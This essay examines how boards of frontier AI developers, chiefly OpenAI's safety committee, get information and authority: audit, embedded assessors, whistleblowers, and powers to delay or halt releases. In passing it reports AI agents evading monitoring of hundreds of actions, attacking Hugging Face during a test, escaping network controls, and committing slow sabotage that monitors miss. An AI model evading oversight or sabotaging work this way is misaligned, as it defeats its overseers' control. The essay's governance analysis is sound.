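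Boeing's directors faced a similar suit over the 737 MAX after crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. Software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that managers decided case by case what to tell directors about it, and that employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. The full board did not discuss the first crash until an optional call more than three weeks later.

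In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the court let the claims against the directors proceed on two grounds. The plaintiffs alleged that the directors had no reporting system for safety, and that they treated the first crash as a public relations problem instead of a warning. The directors settled without admitting wrongdoing, and insurers paid the $237.5 million.

These two boards had almost nothing in place. A safety board that has a mandate, meets and receives briefings would probably satisfy the first part of the test, even if the briefings were poor. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The shareholders alleged that the board had received no report on cybersecurity for more than two years. The judge considered the reporting subpar but did not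 infer bad faith, partly because two functioning committees were responsible for cybersecurity. It also mattered to him that the directors had not let the company break the law.

That last point might be less helpful to an AI company. California now requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a board that ignored repeated breaches could be ignoring violations of law. No court appears to have ruled on that argument. Unlike OpenAI's operating company, the OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with no shareholders who could bring a derivative suit against its directors, so enforcement there falls mainly to attorneys general.

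In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that officers have their own duty to watch for serious problems in their areas and report them upwards. As with directors, a plaintiff must meet the high standard of proving bad faith, so the ruling is more useful against an executive who hides a known danger than against one who writes an incomplete paper.

### Reporting lists and deadlines

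Courts ask whether directors tried to inform themselves, a much lower standard than whether they learned enough to judge a release. A company can go further by requiring executives to address every item on a fixed list and to write "none" where there is nothing to report. Executives would then have to make a false statement to hide a departure from the framework, when before they could just leave the departure out. The list also lets directors know which facts to expect, as Milgrom's argument requires.

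The OpenAI events suggest how to word such a list. A requirement to report every public release would have covered ChatGPT, whether or not anyone thought it was major. If executives had been required to attach the original approvals, directors could have seen which GPT-4 features the joint board had cleared, and Toner would not have had to become suspicious and ask. The India test would have belonged under departures, although executives could have listed it only if they knew about it.

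Incident reports need a deadline as well. California's law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's published rules set no deadline for telling directors, who should hear no later than the government does. Early reports will often be incomplete or wrong, so executives should send what they know and correct it afterwards. Directors should not treat every correction as evidence of concealment.

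The main objection is that giving directors more documents can hide what matters. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that compulsory disclosure to consumers mostly fails because people don't read it and lawmakers keep adding to it. The comparison is imperfect, since directors have a duty to read their papers and can ask questions. But directors are also part-time, and an executive who wants to hide a bad result could comply with the list by putting it deep in a long document.

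A company can control the length of executives' reports more easily than their honesty. The main report could be a few pages long, starting with the worst result and any departure from the framework, with incidents in a short log and raw results in an annex. The company could also require directors to drop an old item before adding a new one, unless both are legally required.

Written reports carry a legal risk that may make staff less frank. Shareholders can often obtain board records before they sue, and lawyers may advise employees to soften anything that would look bad in court. Yet Blue Bell's shareholders based much of their case on what was missing from the minutes. A blunt report protects directors better than no report, provided they discussed it and acted on it. The executive who signed it may be less willing to have such a record, particularly if it shows that he allowed the company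 to skip a test.

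## Information that does not pass through executives

A reporting list makes omissions easier to spot, but executives still fill it in. To check what executives report, directors need to hear from other people, such as internal auditors, outside assessors or the employees who do the work. Executives can weaken any of these channels without breaking a rule, for instance by choosing which questions an assessor may ask or which employees may answer them.

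### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check the company's controls and report to the board independently of the executives they check. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that AI companies should have internal auditors because part-time directors rely on executives for information, and executives may tell directors what they want to hear.

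He based the argument on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide up responsibility for risk. The first line is the staff who make and sell the product and must manage the risks it creates. The second line is specialists in fields such as security and compliance, who help the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is the internal auditors, who take no part in running the business and whose head reports to the board, usually to its audit committee.

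An auditor's main job is to tell directors how far they can trust what executives report. In the earlier example of a monitoring system that caught 48 of 50 acts of sabotage, a chief risk officer would report that result, and an auditor would add that only four of the 50 tests involved slow sabotage, too few to show how well the system catches it.

At an AI developer, Schuett suggested, internal auditors could:

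- examine how staff decide which dangerous capabilities to test for, and find out what other developers test
- try to predict later test results from early ones, to learn how well the results carry over to new conditions
- sit in on discussions of results, since the people who test a model during training are often the people who built it
- hire outside hackers to look for weaknesses in the company's security
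- check whether the company follows its own safety framework, by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents.

An auditor may be a safety board's most useful source of information that does not pass through executives. Frameworks can require a developer to pause when its safeguards are inadequate, but a pause costs so much that the people involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Without an auditor, directors would hear about a breach of the framework mainly from the people who committed it.

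Research in other industries has linked internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be partly because well-run companies hire good auditors. Financial auditors also have settled standards for accounts, and no equivalent exists for frontier safety tests. Schuett conceded that it is difficult to tell what internal audit would have changed in the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman. An auditor could have compared the joint safety board's records with what directors had heard about GPT-4, but only if the audit had covered those records.

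He also described three limits, the first of which is friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4. Schuett thought auditors would plausibly have found flaws in that work and reported them to the board, which might have ordered staff to redo part of it, delaying the release by weeks or months. He thought such a delay would be good for society and possibly for the company. Executives with a launch date may disagree, and auditors need prompt answers from those executives' staff.

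Another danger is capture, in which executives gain informal influence over the people who are supposed to check them. Internal auditors work in the same building as the executives and may hope for a job in research or product. Even if only the board can dismiss the head of audit, a junior auditor may hesitate to embarrass a powerful vice-president. Schuett proposed using outside auditors as well.

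The quality of an audit depends on the auditors' expertise, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett proposed training some professional auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. A team with too little technical knowledge might confirm that staff completed every form but miss that the test a form documented was useless. Directors could then be more confident than they would have been without an audit.

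If auditors, compliance staff and outside evaluators each report separately, directors may get several accounts of one risk and none of another. Schuett recommended that these groups use the same terms and submit joint reports where possible. But someone has to edit a joint report, and if an executive does it, the directors are still reading an executive's summary.

When he revised the article in 2024, Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit function, though he relied on public information and noted that companies might use other names for it. Microsoft's 2025 framework has since placed its frontier AI process under internal audit. Other large listed companies, such as Alphabet and Meta, generally have internal auditors too, but the profession has traditionally concentrated on finance, so these auditors don't necessarily check cyber evaluations. Anthropic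 has had a team tasked with demonstrating how the company's own alignment methods could fail. This is close to an auditor's work, but such a team counts as internal audit only if it can also report directly to the board.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026 six companies promised something similar in public. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". They agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine summarised:

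1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

The fourth layer could matter most to directors. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that the committee is to "receive reports from" the teams operating the controls and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators. OpenAI's 2025 framework does not entitle its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to such reports. To keep this promise, a company would have to give its directors at least two sources of information besides the people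 running the controls.

However, the companies did not promise that the committee would receive complete reports, or receive them before a release. An executive could condense an auditor's findings to a page, attach the auditor's name and arguably still comply with the wording. The internal team is meant both to find problems and to make sure they are fixed. If its members help design a fix, they will be checking their own work at the next audit.

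Auditors must also establish whether controls are "operating as intended", which is an easier standard to meet than being good enough. A monitor built to catch sudden sabotage may work as intended and still miss gradual sabotage. The signatories have no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so each company can choose its own assessor and decide what that assessor measures. They did agree to meet regularly to set standards.

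The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Its text says only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Schuett cites European banking rules as an example of mandatory internal audit and suggests that governments may eventually need to require it of AI developers too. In the meantime, a company could bind itself by writing the four layers into the framework it publishes under California's law.

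### From outside testers to embedded assessors

AI companies have for years given models to outside testers, mostly shortly before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. It reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so anyone who relied on the cards received those findings through OpenAI.

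Embedded assessors are outside evaluators given access to a company's internal models, records and staff for an agreed task. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

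The researchers found, among other things, a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. A director who read only the public version would have known that the monitors had weaknesses but might not have known enough to ask whether the fixes worked.

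A lack of time can limit assessors as much as secrecy can. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site, over three visits, investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. This account comes from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article whose publisher is suing OpenAI.

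In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow. These included time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delaying publication makes sense when a report describes a flaw that attackers could use, but that is no reason to keep the finding from directors, who might be about to approve a release that depends on the fix.

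### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The tasks differ a great deal, as do the limits.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
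| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a further assessment of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

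Apollo has explained its terms in the most detail. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on 1 October, it had listed four claims that a developer must be able to make about its models:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
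- No model has attempted it during internal use.
- Staff could detect the reasoning behind it.

In the November pilot, a team of six will work inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The October proposal had called for persistent, deep access.

Apollo's team can examine relevant code and training data, see the reasoning and rewards recorded in reinforcement learning runs, and question unfinished versions of a model. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it might be unfavourable. This promise is valuable but hard to check, because an assessor who hasn't seen a file can't easily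 tell why the company is withholding it.

Apollo plans two public reports under rules that thezvi quotes at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the removal affects that conclusion. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. These rules will give readers some idea of what is missing, whereas assessors in the summer pilot could not independently reveal what OpenAI had cut.

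METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. It will have samples from the model at different stages and records of the misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work was less extensive than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had written in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

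Transluce's second engagement may be more useful to directors than its first, because it would bring an outsider close to the executives' own reasoning. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the initial six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results inform release decisions.

Goodfire is closest to a contractor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Goodfire's researchers would help with debugging and alignment, and that the company would publish what it discovered. The researchers may make the models safer, but people who help improve a training run are badly placed to give directors an independent verdict on it. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of independence, but an assessor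 that OpenAI might one day buy still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics said these terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to the NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team.

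OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and have a way to get formal statements about things they learn informally. The company also has a real interest in security. Developers worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, and few companies would give a new outsider every internal message.

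Even so, "employee-like" poorly describes an arrangement in which the company chooses whom an assessor may talk to. thezvi welcomed the agreements as worthwhile work with credible partners but concluded that they did not meet the pledge. He also pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the check a safety board would find hardest to make itself. Ranking Anthropic above OpenAI on this evidence would be unfair, because it would compare Anthropic's broad promise with OpenAI's detailed terms.

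In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the safety pilot and Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users. If Apollo can't determine this, directors should treat the question as unanswered. An executive could truthfully report that an outside assessor spent four months at the company and found no subversion, and a director who had not read the assessor's list of limitations would take that as good news.

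A simple calculation shows how much damage a narrow scope can do. Suppose that executives' papers omit 20 of every 100 serious problems, and that an assessor finds half of the omitted problems that fall within its scope. If the scope covers everything, the assessor finds ten and directors miss ten. If only a quarter of the omitted problems fall within it, the assessor finds two or three, and directors miss 17 or 18. More generally, directors miss

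*m*(1 − *sq*)

of the problems, where *m* is the share that executives omit, *s* is the share of those that fall within the assessor's scope, and *q* is the assessor's chance of finding one that does. With the narrow scope, even a perfect assessor would leave directors unaware of 15 problems, more than a mediocre assessor with full access would.

This calculation depends on how many of the problems *omitted* by executives the assessor can look for. An assessor with access to nine-tenths of a company's systems would still find none of these problems if they were all in the other tenth. This can happen without the executives planning it, because the systems they consider too sensitive to show outsiders may also be the ones they would rather not discuss with directors.

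OpenAI linked the November programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. Those commitments include having a board committee receive reports from outside evaluators, so the SSC ought to get the results, but it is not clear that any of the four organisations will report to it directly. Directors could read what Apollo publishes, but that would leave out anything OpenAI had asked Apollo to remove. The reasons for removing it are much weaker for directors, who already have a duty to keep the company's secrets.

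A report at the end of a four-month pilot can't help directors decide whether to release a model in the second month. An assessor could brief the committee privately before each major release, even if the findings were provisional, and publish the report later.

### Employees who contact directors

Employees can tell directors about things auditors haven't thought to look for. They see arguments in meetings, notice when a test gets shorter, and know which of a model's faults worry the people who built it. They may also know only part of what happened, misunderstand a decision, or have a grudge against a manager. Directors should treat a complaint as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

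The anonymous channel that California requires would do little for an urgent problem, because its reports may reach directors only once a quarter. If an OpenAI employee had used such a channel on 27 June 2026 to object to that day's advice to let the cybersecurity evaluation continue, the report might not have reached the directors until late September, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

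Schuett suggested that internal audit could take employees' complaints, though he acknowledged that this is not its usual role. Employees might trust it more than a department under the executives, and it could keep sensitive material within the company. Auditors could also check the facts before going to the board, which would spare directors some mistaken complaints. However, if executives controlled the auditors, the auditors would block the complaint or expose the person who made it, so employees also need a way to reach a director.

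OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 brought the question of staff access to directors before the SSC itself. The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and a third OpenAI body, the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of a leak to The Information about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and said they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

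Each researcher's case was different:

- **Tomek Korbak** was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter says that OpenAI was writing its policies as the investigation went along, and that he made every effort to follow them.
- **Mikita Balesni** worked with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that he discussed the work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
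- **Jasmine Wang** had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove her access, that it failed to do so, and that she reported the matter within minutes after opening a sensitive email by accident.

OpenAI blamed breaches of its information rules and denied retaliation, but both accounts could be partly true. If the rules changed during the investigation, an employee might have broken the latest version while following the one they knew. The researchers also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo. They said they had not been able to answer it because OpenAI had never raised it with them.

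The SSC is better placed than outsiders to settle some of this. Directors could ask which rules applied on the relevant dates, who had approved each contact with outsiders, and whether the company had treated other employees the same way. Someone other than the executives who ordered the dismissals would need to collect the answers, because otherwise the directors would be relying on those executives' account to judge a complaint about them.

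The letter also made requests that do not depend on who was right. It asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak and colleagues feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

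OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, so the first of those fears did not come true. The three researchers still regarded the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge, according to thezvi. But Balesni recalled that outside auditors were already negotiating small improvements to their access in the week he left, so some of the limits probably had causes other than the dismissals.

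The dismissals could weaken outside assessment in a less visible way, because assessors could learn less from employees under the same contract. Assessors depend on employees to explain records and suggest where to look, as Korbak had been doing for METR. Someone who has watched him lose his job may answer only the question asked, particularly if the rules are vague.

If only four people know about a test result, an executive who hears of a complaint about it can guess who made it, even if the complaint is anonymous. Directors can reduce this risk by asking about the subject in general terms, or by having an auditor examine several tests at once. A company could also state in writing that employees may tell the safety board anything relevant to safety, however confidential. It could still punish leaks to newspapers or competitors, but employees would no longer have to guess whether they could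 safely speak to a director.

### What makes a channel independent

Even an honest, skilled assessor employed by another organisation can tell directors little that executives did not want them to know. Whether that happens depends largely on five arrangements.

If executives choose the assessor, they can avoid organisations known for harsh reports, and organisations that want more work have a reason to be gentle. In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 dealt with this problem in financial auditing by making a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's outside auditor. An AI company could voluntarily give its safety board the same power over assessors. The board would also need to approve the appointment and dismissal of the head of internal audit.

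The company normally pays for an outside assessment, whoever signs the contract, and an assessor that refuses company money may have to depend on donors with views of their own. Directors can do more about who controls the budget than about where the money comes from. If the safety board sets the fee and the length of the work at the start, executives cannot cut either after an awkward finding. An assessor may care more about early access to models or a future partnership than about the fee, so these count as payment too.

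Executives need some say in an assessment's scope, since they know which systems are dangerous to touch. But assessors should be able to follow a finding beyond the original question and appeal any refusal to the safety board. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on oversight and dispute resolution. If executives make the final decision in such disputes, they still control the scope. The board could also reserve a small part of each assessor's time for its own unannounced questions.

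Executives should be able to correct factual errors and protect secrets in any version of the assessors' findings that the public will read. In the directors' version, they should add a reply rather than change the text. Assessors could send the board a list of every change the company requested, including those they refused. The board could then see whether the requests were mostly factual corrections, which might mean the assessors had been careless, or mostly for milder wording, which would suggest that executives were trying to tone down the findings.

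If an assessor's report goes to executives first, they have time to fix the problem, but also time to prepare the directors to dismiss it. Sending it to both groups on the same day avoids most of that risk and keeps most of the benefit. The assessor should also be able to meet the safety board with no executives present. Directors can then ask what the assessor wanted to see but could not, which may be hard to answer candidly in front of the executives who decide whether to invite the assessor back.

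## Authority to change or stop a proposal

Directors may learn from an auditor or an employee that a proposal is flawed and still be unable to change or stop it. Their powers under company rules can range from commenting on a proposal to dismissing the chief executive. Even a strong power may be less effective than it seems if directors know too little to use it or if employees and investors won't accept the result.

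### A ladder of powers

In the earlier example, a monitoring system caught 48 of 50 acts of sabotage by an AI agent, but only two of the four that the agent spread over many small steps. Suppose directors learn this a week before the release.

| Power | What the board could do about slow sabotage |
|---|---|
| To be consulted | Tell executives about it, and hope they act |
| To delay | Hold the release for three weeks |
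| To order tests | Have evaluators try 50 slow attempts instead of four |
| To hire advisers | Ask an outside expert whether those tests are realistic |
| To amend | Release the agent, but only for tasks that take less than an hour |
| To refuse | Block this release and wait for a better proposal |
| To stop training | Halt work on a successor that may have the same fault |
| To dismiss the chief executive | Replace the person responsible for the proposal |

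A board with one of the stronger powers may still need a weaker one. If directors can delay a release but can't order tests, executives may spend the delay preparing the launch, and the board will know no more than before. If it can order tests but not delay the release, the results may arrive too late. Directors who can refuse a proposal can also tell executives what would change their minds, but they have to know what to ask for and depend on executives to come back with it.

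Amending a proposal takes more technical knowledge than any of the board's other powers over it. Directors who order a particular safeguard may choose one that doesn't work. They would do better to require a result, such as catching 45 of 50 slow attempts, and let engineers decide how to achieve it.

The power to stop training covers dangers that arise before anyone proposes a release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no proposed release for a board to refuse. Engineers can usually resume a training run from a saved copy of the model, so a pause wastes time and computing but seldom destroys the work.

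Dismissing the chief executive does not by itself stop slow sabotage. When a board is testing a proposal, the power to dismiss is useful mainly as a threat, since executives who ignore the board's order to run more tests could lose their jobs.

### Formal and real authority

A board could hold every power in the table and still decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. In its model, one party has the right to decide and the other makes proposals. One of its examples is a board and its management.

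Directors and executives can both work to find out what the possible plans would lead to. If directors learn enough, they choose the plan they like best, whatever executives recommend. If only executives know enough, directors approve the executives' plan, because one they picked without that knowledge would probably be worse. If neither group knows enough, no plan proceeds, because some plans would do serious damage.

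Suppose a board informs itself on 20% of proposals and executives know enough on 90%. Out of 100 proposals, directors make their own choice on 20. Executives know enough on 72 of the other 80, and the board follows them. Nothing proceeds on the remaining eight. The board has formal authority over all 100 proposals, but executives have real authority over 72 of them. The percentages are invented, but the method is the paper's: if the board informs itself with probability *E* and executives with probability *e*, then

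- the board chooses in *E* of cases
- executives choose in (1 − *E*)*e*
- nothing proceeds in (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*).

Directors lose less by relying on executives when the executives want the same things they do. Aghion and Tirole found that investigating more has a drawback, because executives who expect the board to overrule them have less reason to prepare their proposals well.

The table below scores the outcomes for the board, where 100 means it always gets its favourite plan. The second row assumes that executives prepare as carefully as before when the board doubles its own investigations. The third row assumes that their preparation falls in proportion to their chance of getting their way. The scores don't account for the directors' time.

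| Board informs itself on | Executives know enough on | Score if the executives' favourite plan is worth 50 to the board | Score if it is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 56 | 78 |
| 40% | 90% | 67 | 83 |
| 40% | 67.5% | 60 | 72 |

Directors gain by investigating more when executives want something quite different from the board, even though executives then prepare less. The extra investigation leaves the board worse off if the two sides mostly agree.

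This drawback doesn't apply to everything a safety board checks. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, and more monitoring makes people behave better. Checking whether staff ran a test that the safety framework required is monitoring of this kind, so directors have no reason to limit it. Designing a release plan is closer to the paper's model, and executives may bring less careful plans to directors who redesign every one.

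An uninformed board can also use its formal authority to demand proof that a proposal isn't harmful. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one plausible plan would harm whoever has the right to decide. That person can withhold approval until the other side proves that the proposal isn't the harmful one, provided that she can verify the proof. Directors who couldn't design a test for slow sabotage could likewise refuse to approve the agent until executives produce a test that an outside assessor has checked. This seems a strong reason to give a safety board the power to refuse proposals even if its members are not experts.

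### What OpenAI's safety board may do

When OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Four months later, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. This wording leaves it unclear whether the committee could order a delay alone.

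OpenAI also wrote in 2024 that the SSC would approve a new framework with clear criteria for launching models. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, however, leadership decides on changes to that document. OpenAI may have meant a different framework, but if it meant this one, the committee lost an important power within seven months.

The committee's strongest formal powers come from an agreement with Delaware and California. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The two states' attorneys general, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan and set conditions for not objecting to it.

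Under the Delaware conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the SSC may require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release, even if the model is below the company's own danger thresholds. The committee can therefore amend a proposal by demanding stronger safeguards, and it isn't limited to enforcing thresholds that executives set. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave it neither power. For example, directors could now act if they thought several moderate capabilities were dangerous in combination, even if no single one had crossed a threshold.

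OpenAI agreed to the same power in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). It also agreed that the foundation and the company would sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The memorandum says this right is to be consistent with practice before the restructuring. If the SSC's practice was to receive a briefing and object when it saw a problem, the contract may have preserved only that, rather than requiring the SSC's prior consent. OpenAI had to give the contract to the attorney general, but the contract does not seem to be public.

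Neither state's terms expressly allow the SSC to order a test or hire an outside expert, although a committee that can halt a release can usually get a test by asking for one. The foundation may use the company's employees and technology without paying for them, and if it and the company disagree about what it reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. Directors could therefore get a great deal of technical help, but from employees of the company whose proposal they were checking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions outside expert opinions only as something the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's executive safety group, may request.

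California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end it without the state's consent. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before materially changing the SSC's authority, but that clause doesn't require the attorney general's permission. The terms apply only to the state and OpenAI. If executives ignored a committee member's objections, the member could complain to the attorney general, but the memorandum gives directors no right to enforce it themselves.

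### Does the committee have the "final say"?

News reports have described these powers more strongly than OpenAI does. The Chinese technology outlet CNMO reported in September 2026 that the SSC made the final decision on releasing new models, including GPT-6 Astra. Under the Preparedness Framework, however, leadership makes "all final decisions", the SSC may review them, and the full board may reverse them. Paul Christiano, a researcher who studies how to keep AI systems under human control, joined the SSC that month and described its role as "overseeing risk management" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026).

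These descriptions are easier to reconcile if one separates the power to block a release from the power to approve one. Under the 2025 terms, the SSC can stop a release that leadership wants, but nothing in either state's published terms lets it order a release that leadership opposes. "Final say" is a fair summary for releases if the contract also requires leadership to get the committee's approval. Otherwise, a model can be released without a committee vote.

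| Document | What the SSC can do about a release | What the full board can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, May 2024 | Make recommendations to the full board | Receives the recommendations |
| OpenAI's update, September 2024 | Delay it, "along with the full board" | Delay it, with the SSC |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Review the decision and require reports | Reverse it or order a different course |
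| Delaware's conditions, October 2025 | Require safeguards or halt the release | Not stated |
| California's memorandum, October 2025 | The same, plus an "effective approval right" by contract | Not stated |

OpenAI has not updated its published procedure to match the states' terms. Its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework still refers readers to the 2025 procedure for deployment decisions, and that procedure has no step at which the SSC approves anything. Staff may follow internal instructions that include such a step, but an employee who had only the public documents would not know that a release might need the committee's approval.

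The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported the power to stop a release, but also quoted Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter later testified that the company did not resist two delays the SSC requested. This is some evidence against Weissman's view, although a company can agree to a delay more easily than it can give up a product. Weissman's test is also too strict, because outsiders would see nothing if executives dropped a plan they expected directors to block.

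### Training and internal use

The states' terms are much clearer about releases than about earlier stages. Under the memorandum, the SSC oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and its approval right covers the company's actions there. Development usually includes training, so the approval right probably does too. But the clause on halting mentions only the release of models or AI systems. The SSC could argue that pausing a training run is an obvious mitigation measure, and the company could answer that the clause makes halting a release the most drastic step the SSC can require.

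Internal use is harder to classify. OpenAI often treats it as deployment, as in the Preparedness Framework and the stages it listed in November 2026. However, most people would not say a company had released a model if it only gave it to its own engineers. On the natural reading, the SSC has a say in whether employees get a powerful new agent, but it may not have express power to stop this. The OpenAI framework from May 2026 covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around the company's oversight.

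OpenAI has stopped training several times, but it is not public whether the SSC asked for any of the stoppages or approved the restarts. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that after an agent in training got past the company's network controls on 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a system called the Control Room that can cut off further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Staff shouldn't have to wait for directors to meet before giving that instruction, but an 11-day stoppage leaves plenty of time to ask a committee whether the fix is good enough for work to resume.

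If the SSC has no power over training, it could approve every release and still have no say in the decisions that matter most. Christiano wrote that AI systems able to do AI research without people might arrive within several months to several years, and that the resulting acceleration could lead to a permanent loss of human control. A company could reach that point with a model it never offered to customers. OpenAI should therefore state in its published rules that the committee can stop a training run or an internal deployment. If the committee already has that power, saying so would not restrict the company further.

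### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's directors have used the power to dismiss the chief executive once. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman and removed him from the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave almost no details.

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business and had the legal authority to replace Sam Altman as chief executive without investors' approval. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat and no vote. OpenAI had warned investors that its mission came before their returns. WilmerHale's later review found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, although in its view Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full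 inquiry and without warning the people most affected.

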